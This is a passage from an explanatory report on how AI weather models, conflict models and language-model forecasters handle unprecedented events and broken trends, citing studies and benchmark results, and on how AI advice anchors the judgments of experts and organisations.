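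The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Their forecasts of record heat were too cool, and their forecasts of record cold were too warm. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the predictions. If the old record is 40°C and a model never forecasts more than that, for example, its forecast will be at least 1 degree too low on a day that reaches 41°C and at least 4 degrees too low on a day that reaches 44°C. HRES's error barely changed with the margin for cold records, and for heat and wind records it grew much less than the AI models' errors did.

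One reason to doubt that the problem is really extrapolation is the way the test picks its cases. A model that predicted record heat every day would score very well if researchers tested it only on days when a record fell. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, and it rewards models for predicting unprecedented events too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on cases where the forecasts had exceeded the old record, whether or not the weather then did. That left far fewer cases, but HRES still performed better.

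The other reason is that these AI models give a single forecast and learn by minimizing squared error, which rewards them for predicting an average. If 38°C and 44°C are equally likely, the best single forecast by that measure is 41°C, which is too low if the temperature reaches 44°C. This probably explains some of the shortfall. However, averaging matters more at longer lead times, when more outcomes are possible, and the AI models were furthest behind HRES at short lead times. Difficulty with values outside the training data better explains that gap.

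Record-breaking weather is a mild kind of novelty, because the physical laws were the same in 2020 as in 1979 and only the values were new.

### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

A more direct test is to remove part of the past from the training data and see what the model can no longer forecast. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this test on FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is missing from the record.

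The researchers measured each storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa); lower pressure means a stronger storm. They removed every snapshot of the world's weather in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which took out roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the training data. For comparison, they trained other versions of the model on the full data, on data with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept, and on data without strong cyclones in just one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

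| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | about the same |
| Strong cyclones removed worldwide | pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin | many storms in that basin fell well below 970 hPa, though most forecasts were worse than with full data |

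The second row shows that having less data did not cause the failure in the third. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken. The old inflation model made the same kind of mistake when it kept returning to an outdated average.

An organization using that version would have had little warning that it could underestimate a strong cyclone. It forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones about as well as the version trained on all the data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated a problem.

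The experiment covers one fairly old model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI weather models because those models learn in much the same way. Their expectation is reasonable but still a guess.

### Precedent from somewhere else

The last row of the table is more encouraging. A model trained without any strong cyclones from the western Pacific could still forecast some of them, apparently because its training data included strong cyclones from other oceans. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms in the test, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

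The same group found what looks like a natural example in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*). An average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 kilometres wide. The highest such average for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, the European centre's AI model, predicted a peak above 50 millimetres. FuXi predicted the storm's timing and location, but its predicted peak was below the old local maximum.

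Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could forecast the Dubai storm correctly. It could learn from weaker storms near Dubai and extend the pattern upward, which they call extrapolation, or learn from storms at least as strong in other places, which they call translocation. They found many storms that strong elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north, produced by the same kind of weather system. Distant regions also influenced what GraphCast and AIFS predicted for Dubai. Experiments with further training pointed to translocation too, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation.

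This evidence is weaker than that from the cyclone experiment because GraphCast and AIFS were not retrained from scratch without the distant storms, which would have cost too much. The Dubai case also doesn't show that AI models forecast better than physics-based ones, since the European centre's physics-based model predicted the rain quite accurately too.

Still, whether an event is unprecedented depends on which places and measurements one considers. The storm was new to Dubai but fairly ordinary for the northern hemisphere. Even in Dubai, the wind and humidity were each within their historical range, and only the amount of moisture they carried north together was new. The ministry's neighbour may be similar. It has never had both a departed patron and an unpaid army, but other countries have had one or both.

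A distant case is useful when it shares a mechanism with the new one. When FourCastNet was trained without strong tropical cyclones, its training data still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help it forecast the strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water, while storms further from the equator draw theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so low pressure goes with different winds in each.

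Political cases can be just as misleading. Afghanistan's government collapsed in August 2021 while the last American troops were still leaving. But after Soviet troops left in February 1989, the Afghan government they had supported lasted until April 1992, a few months after Soviet aid stopped. If the neighbour's ruler depends more on his patron's money than on its soldiers, the 1992 case is the better guide, and the late army pay should worry the ministry more than the empty barracks. An advisor that matched cases by the words "foreign troops withdrew" would miss the importance of the money.

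### What newer weather models get right

Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast. Newer models give many possible forecasts, which lets them represent uncertainty and avoid the averaging problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these newer models with the European centre's physics-based equivalent on 178 tropical cyclones, using about 50 forecasts per storm from each model.

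The AI models predicted the storms' locations well. In 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability to a storm's actual positions than the physics-based model did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms the researchers could compare. GenCast, an older AI model, did so for 78 percent. Both AI models' advantage in CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, was also larger around cyclones than over the world as a whole, which is evidence against the idea that AI forecasts are good only in ordinary weather.

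FGN and GenCast still predicted peak winds that were too weak, especially at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based model's predictions were closer to the reference data. The AI models' uncertainty estimates were also imperfectly calibrated.

This may come from errors in the record rather than an inability to go beyond it. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and FGN and GenCast produced winds and pressures close to ERA5's, even after further training on data with stronger winds. An advisor can therefore reproduce errors in how people recorded the past, as well as being limited by what happened in it. A foreign ministry would face the same problem if its database left out failed coups that governments had covered up.

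The cyclone results don't overturn those of Zhang and colleagues, because most of the 178 storms were not records. The cyclone study also included only storms that had reached hurricane strength, so it can't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form. Messori and colleagues found that only a handful of the 73 studies they reviewed dealt explicitly with record-breaking events. In those, physics-based models generally did better, but almost all the evidence concerned models that give a single forecast.

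One event in the review shows precedent both helping and hurting the same forecast. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location more accurately than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. The researchers who studied it suspect that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually travel. But the AI models did not reproduce the abruptness of the drop, which made this front unusual.

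A better representation of physics doesn't always improve an AI model's forecasts, though these results might suggest it would. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained AI models to run the weather backward. One was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backward fails almost at once, because small errors grow very quickly. The researchers attribute this difference to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. When they used Pangu-Weather versions with one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, errors grew more as they do in a physics-based model, but the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.

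A forecasting model can represent the physics less faithfully than another model and still predict the weather more accurately, at least on ordinary days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing physics also explains why AI models struggle to predict gray swans. For now, the most consistent gains in the review come from hybrids, in which an AI model corrects a physics-based model's forecast or the two models run together.

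Which forecaster is more useful also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In a comparison on extreme temperatures and winds described by Messori and colleagues, HRES caught more of the extremes, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more useful to users who could protect themselves cheaply, and AIFS to those who would have to spend a lot on protection. If an evacuation plan costs little relative to the lives it could save, the ministry is in the first group and should accept more false alarms.

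### Countries with no recent violence

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) separate countries with recent violence from those that have long been at peace. Conflict is comparatively easy to predict in the first group, because recent violence is a very good predictor of more violence. They call predicting outbreaks in the second group the hard problem, because these outbreaks are rare and the country's own record of violence gives almost no sign of them.

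The rarity alone makes warnings hard to use. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. These figures are invented, as are those in the table:

| | Countries with recent violence | Countries long at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Years with conflict | 400 | 10 |
| Correct warnings | 320 | 8 |
| False alarms | 60 | 99 |
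| Share of warnings that are correct | 84% | 7% |

The model tells dangerous years from safe ones equally well in both columns, but a diplomat covering the second group would see about 12 false alarms for every correct warning. A model that always predicted peace for that group would be right 99 percent of the time and miss every war. A model's overall score combines both groups, so a high score can come almost entirely from the easy one. This weakness also affects the weather averages and fits the UN crisis expert's complaint about forecasts of new conflicts.

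Mueller and Rauh looked for additional signals in more than four million newspaper articles. Their software reduced the articles to a set of topics, and a statistical model learned how the mix of topics changes before violence breaks out. News topics helped most in the hard cases, where the record of past violence was least useful for prediction. Mueller and Rauh also argue that prevention can be worth paying for despite many false alarms, because a war in a peaceful country destroys so much.

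Their method is a political form of translocation. A country at peace for decades has no recent outbreaks of conflict to learn from, so the model applies patterns from countries that have had them. That works if the same news means the same thing in different places. News coverage in Nemkova's conflict study was very uneven, which is a reason to doubt that this always holds.

The weather evidence's warning about averages also applies to institutions, since it is a matter of arithmetic. The advice to look for precedent elsewhere and check that the mechanism is the same probably applies too. The success of the physics-based models is much less applicable. HRES can go beyond the record because its equations hold for temperatures that nobody has measured. No theory of coups is nearly as reliable, so the success of HRES is weak support for an expert who overrides an AI advisor on the basis of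 a theory.

In other respects, the ministry's task is harder than weather forecasting. Air obeys the same physical laws over Dubai as over Texas, while armies and parliaments follow local rules that people can change. Generals may also read a forecast of a coup and act on it. And a patron's departure may change how coups come about, a kind of change that the weather tests barely examine.

A language model has one advantage over GraphCast in that its training text includes historians' explanations of why governments fell. It may therefore be able to reason from a cause to an outcome that has no close match in the record. Tests of weather models can't show whether this helps, because those models learn from numbers alone.

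The makers of a conflict model could adapt the cyclone experiment: remove from the training data every country that lost a foreign patron, retrain the model, and test whether it still predicts a higher risk for those countries after the patron leaves. With so few cases, the result would be imprecise. This would be far harder to do with a language model, because accounts of the fall of Kabul in 2021 are spread throughout its training text.

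## How language-model forecasters do when trends break

The best language-model systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on the questions forecasters usually face, most of which have yes-or-no answers and concern events within a few months. When researchers asked how high a fast-growing quantity would go, the more capable models often did worse. They gave too much weight to the latest trend, not to the long-run average.

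### Level with the best people

ForecastBench, an ongoing contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates the dataset questions from time series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce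 a gap like the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent, so the case for parity is weaker for them.

The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and machines that answered different questions. Its statistical adjustment for the difference in questions becomes less reliable with time. The margins of error also overlap a lot, which fits the two being about equal better than it fits an AI lead.

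Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the first point more forcefully, objecting that the human baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from people working largely alone. The company sells superforecasters' predictions. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers, and in earlier trials teams beat individuals, so the baseline probably understates what they can do. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently not reported the results by November 19. On that date, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, still cited the July results after talking with the institute's staff.

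Metaculus has people and bots compete in the same season, so the bots aren't measured against a frozen human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where 0 is a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points.

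A statistically insignificant gap doesn't prove that bots and professionals forecast equally well. For spring 2026, when the professionals led by 1.25 points, Metaculus gives a 95 percent interval from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Most bots are also much weaker than the best ones, so an organization can't assume that its own AI advisor forecasts as well as the best ones. A team of all 274 bots lost the summer contest by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

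Still, language models' forecasting has recently improved a lot, and this has changed some sceptics' minds. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, abandons his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but when he wrote, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

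### Ordinary questions and market prices

Good Judgment's second objection is about the questions. It values market questions because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. But its own examples include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past sports and climate records help a great deal in answering both. All 297 scored questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved by May, so few left much time for a trend to break.

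The company also points out that models may copy market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the platform's price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus examined 423,396 resolved forecasts to see whether entrants improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After correction for multiple tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test put entrants at a slight disadvantage because it compared them with a market price ten days newer than the one they saw. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard would have done at least as well by submitting the older price unchanged.

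The institute also runs models without the tools that competitors add on the same questions, both with and without the price. These models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

The superforecasters saw the market prices too, so the models' access to them didn't make the contest unfair. A price is often good evidence, and a forecast close to it doesn't prove that the model copied it. But a model that needs a price to forecast well is of little use to a foreign ministry whose question has no market, and a model that copies a price also copies the market's mistakes. An advisor that copied Polymarket on the first day of the Iran war would have given the regime a 55 percent chance of collapse by the end of 2027.

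Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that illustrates this dependence. The newspaper compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI system did no better than the market. Before one meeting it listed Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices as its "outside view", although a price reflects other people's current judgment and is not a record of similar cases.

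Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, the market-implied probability was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast fluctuated below 90 percent. The superforecasters were right, and Good Judgment says they were also right about the Fed after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because Good Judgment chose the examples and a 90 percent forecast has a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a certain one when the event happens.

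Neither contest tests every kind of advice organizations want. The ministry's gas contract raises a conditional question: how likely is the neighbour's government to fall if the ministry signs? Alexander reports that the institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

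### When fast growth stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested how language models forecast when a growth trend breaks. They began with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and go to war. Software played the games. The researchers paused each one partway through and gave language models a report on its history. The worlds were new, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training.

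The models forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or population at seven horizons. Each forecast consisted of five quantiles, the values that the outcome had a 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with CRPS and ranked the models by an index of general capability. A rank correlation of +1 between capability and accuracy would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

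At the shortest horizon the correlation was +0.67, so more capable models forecast better. At the longest it was −0.42.

The reversal came from quantities that can collapse. The treasury, for example, ended more than 40 percent below its peak in 91 percent of the games. More capable models did worse at the longest horizon on treasury, territory, population and number of cities, though only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. They did slightly better on overall score and on the number of technologies, which can't fall. Their worse performance came mostly from the 90 percent quantile, which they raised to keep pace with recent growth.

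To find out which feature of the game mattered, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Each day

new infections = β × susceptible × infected / population

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. Suppose β is 0.3 and a tenth of infected people recover each day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows by 20 percent a day. A public-health measure that cuts β to 0.09 makes it shrink by 1 percent a day.

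The models received 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Growth of 20 percent a day would multiply the count by about 42 quadrillion over 210 days, but no simulated population exceeded a million. For comparison, the models also forecast series that grew by steady amounts and then dropped.

| What the models forecast | Correlation of capability with accuracy | 95% interval |
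|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Steady growth, then a drop | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

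A drop alone therefore doesn't cause the reversal. An appendix describes the steady-growth relation as absent rather than positive, but neither is a reversal. The researchers didn't test fast growth that continues, where bold extrapolation would presumably work well.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had already broken, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles test is better evidence of this because the researchers didn't select its 1,339 seasons by severity. The seasons come from individual states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. More capable models did better on measles two weeks ahead (+0.64), but worse from around eight weeks.

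Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on recent US data and +0.22 on old epidemics, neither distinguishable from zero. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that fast growth with a risk of a break triggers the reversal, and flu outbreaks grow more slowly than measles outbreaks. The flu results therefore support their explanation, though only seven models were tested on old epidemics.

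### The recent trend as precedent

The errors in these experiments come from extrapolating trends. Suppose protests in the neighbouring country numbered 5, 10, 20 and 40 over the last four months. If they kept doubling, there would be about 42 million a month in 20 months. If they instead rose by 10 a month, there would be 240. Extending a doubling trend for too long can therefore produce a much larger error than extending steady growth. A weak model that doesn't detect the doubling avoids that error, but only by accident.

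In the measles test, the long-run record would have been a better guide than the twelve weeks of data the models had seen. Epidemics there rose and fell season after season as the disease ran out of people to infect, so the downturn was not a structural break. The simulated epidemics did include a break, when the intervention reduced transmission, but their growth would eventually have ended anyway. So the study is stronger evidence about missed turning points than about changes in the underlying process.

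These results suggest that an organization worried about its AI advisor relying too much on the past could make the advisor's long-range forecasts worse by telling it to give more weight to recent data.

### How a yes-or-no score can hide the error

When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. To rule out an effect of the question format, they also converted the quantile forecasts for the four collapsible quantities into yes-or-no probabilities. For these same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS.

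A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the ministry wants to know how many refugees will cross the border next month, and two advisors answer:

- Advisor A gives an 80 percent chance of 10,000 and a 20 percent chance of 20,000.
- Advisor B gives a 90 percent chance of 10,000 and a 10 percent chance of 200,000.

It turns out that 10,000 people come. For the question of whether more than 15,000 would come, A's Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04 and B's is 0.1² = 0.01, so B scores better.

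CRPS also counts how far each forecast stretched. A was wrongly holding back 20 percent of its probability over a range of 10,000 people, and B was holding back 10 percent over a range of 190,000:

CRPS for A = 0.2² × 10,000 = 400

CRPS for B = 0.1² × 190,000 = 1,900

Lower is better on both scores, so B now loses by a wide margin. 20,000 and 200,000 count the same on the yes-or-no question because both are above 15,000. Which score matters depends on the decision. B is the better advisor if the ministry only has to decide whether to open a second reception centre, but a poor one if the ministry must rent beds for the worst plausible month.

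The training described earlier would also favour B, because it rewards models by Brier score on resolved yes-or-no questions. Merrill and colleagues recommend that tests include either a score like CRPS or yes-or-no questions with very high thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill and Karger work, has said it will add quantile questions to ForecastBench.

The study's title still makes the more capable models look worse than they were. Outcomes should fall below a forecaster's 90 percent quantile 90 percent of the time. On average across models, they did so only 21 percent of the time in the measles test, for forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, and 61 percent of the time in the game. Most forecasts were therefore too low, though the more capable models came closer to 90 percent.

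The language models lost because their overshoots were so large. In CRPS, the penalty for a 90 percent quantile is 0.9 points for every unit it is too low and 0.1 points for every unit it is too high. If there are 1,000 measles cases, an estimate of 500 gets a penalty of 0.9 × 500 = 450, while an estimate of 100,000 gets 0.1 × 99,000 = 9,900, which is 22 times as much.

A few models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while three fairly weak models from the French company Mistral averaged about 400. Without those three, the measles correlation shrinks to about −0.2 and is no longer significant, but it strengthens when the researchers instead keep only the most capable model from each family of releases. Choosing a weaker model would be a poor remedy because its upper estimates are too low most of the time. Someone who knew the population size could discard many of the most extreme forecasts.

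### Knowing about the break and ignoring it

The models in the main tests were given only numbers, which may not have been enough to identify an epidemic or a housing bubble. Merrill and colleagues tried several hints. One was the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue", which didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped only partly with house prices.

Naming the subject had uneven effects. When the prompt included the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices also rose above zero. These gains may come partly from memory, because a model that knows the city and the date could recall what happened next.

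The measles hint avoided that difficulty because it mentioned only a communicable disease, without the name, place or year. With the hint, the correlation for forecasts 20 weeks ahead rose from −0.50 to −0.08. This large gain from one sentence suggests that capable models can use the general record of epidemics once they recognize that it applies.

Naming the country and period made no difference in the hyperinflation cases. Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly what had been happening to each economy, so lack of knowledge does not explain the result.

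A language model can mention that a trend might break and still forecast that it will continue. Given Brazilian price data from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)". It continued, "But following the trend", and gave a median about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. Over 48 months, the longest horizon in this test, a monthly growth factor 39 percent too high would compound to an error of that size.

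The forecast barely reflected the currency reform, if at all, but an organization that read the advisor's reasoning might assume it did because the reasoning mentioned the reform. Similarly, if the ministry's advisor wrote a paragraph about the departed troops, that would be weak evidence that their departure had affected the probability given below it.

### Size, further training and reasoning

More capable models also differ from less capable ones in many other ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Two had 70 billion parameters and two had 405 billion. At each size, one version had been trained only to continue text, and the other had been trained further to act as an assistant. All four continued 100 simulated epidemics number by number.

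Larger model size and further training both made forecasts 210 days ahead worse. Further training increased the error at least tenfold in 41 percent of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger one. At the same horizon, it never caused a tenfold increase on series that grew steadily without a drop. The comparison doesn't show which part of the further training is responsible, and continuing a list of numbers is a different task from stating quantiles as an advisor would.

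Letting models reason longer doesn't seem to solve the problem. Most of the tests on series of numbers kept reasoning to a minimum, which could have handicapped the best models. But when the researchers turned on extended reasoning for three of them in 300 measles seasons, errors at the longest horizons barely changed. In the game, the correlation among models that reasoned was −0.56, though with only eleven models this was not quite statistically significant.

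Merrill and colleagues saw no sign that the reversal was weaker in the most capable models they tested. But the newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and several stronger ones have appeared since, so their data don't show whether the reversal persists in current systems.

### When models avoid extreme moves

Language models can also expect too little change. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how shares in 40 medium-sized companies would move over three and six months. The models chose among five classes. A rise or fall of more than 15 percent counted as strong, and a change of less than 5 percent as neutral.

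Strong moves made up 73 percent of the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted a strong move in only 16 percent of its forecasts, even with news about the companies, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 0.5 percent. Six months ahead and with news, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 5.6 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7 percent, both below the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

The strong classes are so wide that even a forecaster with no idea which way the shares would go should pick one of them. If six-month changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 30 percent, each strong class has a probability of about 31 percent and the neutral class only 13 percent. The models may have been cautious because they underestimated how much such shares move, or because they answered with the average change instead of the most likely class.

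Tan and colleagues call this a conservative bias and note that their fixed thresholds contribute to it, since a calmer market would have produced fewer strong moves. Shares also tend to rise and fall together, so the test contains fewer than 234 independent cases per horizon. Claude Opus 5 was an exception at six months, when it was right 37.6 percent of the time, well above chance, but at three months it was right only 13.7 percent of the time.

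Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.6. In one, it overestimated Brazilian prices by a factor of millions, and in the other it almost never predicted that a volatile share would move by more than 15 percent. The same model can therefore follow a trend much too far in one task and predict too little movement in another. The data may explain part of the difference, because prices climb smoothly in a hyperinflation while share prices jump about. The answer format may also matter, since one task asked for a range of values and the other for a single label.

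Forecasters can also underestimate steep growth. Alexander reports that both humans and AIs have repeatedly done so when forecasting progress in AI. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. An advisor adjusted to distrust steep growth because of the measles results would probably have given an even lower figure.

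## How the advice reaches an organization's decision

An advisor's answer of 2 percent can lead a ministry to cancel an evacuation plan only if an analyst puts the figure in a briefing, colleagues accept it, and a minister is willing to take responsibility for the decision. The ministry then files the decision, and next year's advisor may read the file. Precedent could gain influence at any of these points.

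No published study appears to have followed AI advice all the way to an organization's decision, or to have shown that it moved a real institution toward precedent in a new situation. Some of the individual steps have good evidence behind them, but nearly all of it comes from routine tasks, and some of it concerns people who weren't using AI. The claim that AI advisors make institutions rely more on precedent is, for now, an inference from these findings.

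### The first number in the room

Anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates toward it even if it is irrelevant, affects people even when no computer is involved. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, as much as they swayed students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

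Researchers measure the pull of advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it. An analyst who starts at 30 percent, reads the advisor's 2 percent and settles on 16 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

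Giving advice that much weight isn't necessarily a mistake, and the experts' errors shrank on average. But in 67 of the 560 assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold, and in 38 of those 67, the expert's original side was correct.

The pull of AI advice also affects financial choices. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then each saw either a bold or a cautious portfolio from an AI. About 37 percent of the difference between the two portfolios carried over into their final choices. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their returns for that risk.

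It isn't clear that AI anchors people more than a human advisor would. Choi and colleagues describe earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that people rely less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm does better, while others found that people prefer the algorithm. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) describe a forecasting game with 69 players. Those who saw advice from two AI systems still gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess.

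All three experiments tested individuals who had already formed a view. In a ministry, the briefing may arrive before anyone has formed one, and people then discuss it, so any estimate of the effect on a group is an extrapolation. Suppose five analysts would have said 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and each gives the advisor's 2 percent a weight of 0.44. Their answers become roughly 6, 12, 18, 23 and 29 percent. The average drops from 30 to 18 percent. The range narrows from 40 points to about 22, so the analysts agree more closely even though they have learned nothing from each other.

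An official who expects the minister to consult a chatbot might try to compensate. If the chatbot will give an estimate of 2 percent and the official believes the right figure is 30, the official can write 58 so that the minister's average of the two is 30. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a rule of this kind, and it reduced the players' average error without eliminating it, partly because players also gave some weight to their own first guesses. The rule could also backfire badly if the minister never consulted the chatbot and saw only the 58 percent.

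### Experts who defer

Staff may also let an AI make choices that never appear as a number. The best test of this among professionals comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI involved. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference (working out causes from data) a dataset about a fictional farming cooperative and asked them to recommend whether the cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The specialists worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026).

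On four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the specialists didn't know this. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. Specialists who had already taken a side were still 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069).

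Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

Deferring didn't obviously make these analyses worse, since both options were defensible. The AI probably helped with the rest of the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it.

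The ministry is also choosing between defensible options when it picks a reference class. If its advisor habitually favoured the broadest class with the longest record, the analysts might well go along and remember the choice as their own. But the agent in the trial favoured options at random, so the trial provides no evidence about which options a real advisor would favour.

In a new situation, the best answer may be "I don't know", and AI seems to make people much less willing to give it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, and the AI provided almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent.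 In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

In a later experiment, the researchers paid people ten cents for each right answer, charged them ten cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. This helped a little. People with AI declined 8 percent of questions instead of 2 percent, but people without AI declined 41 percent.

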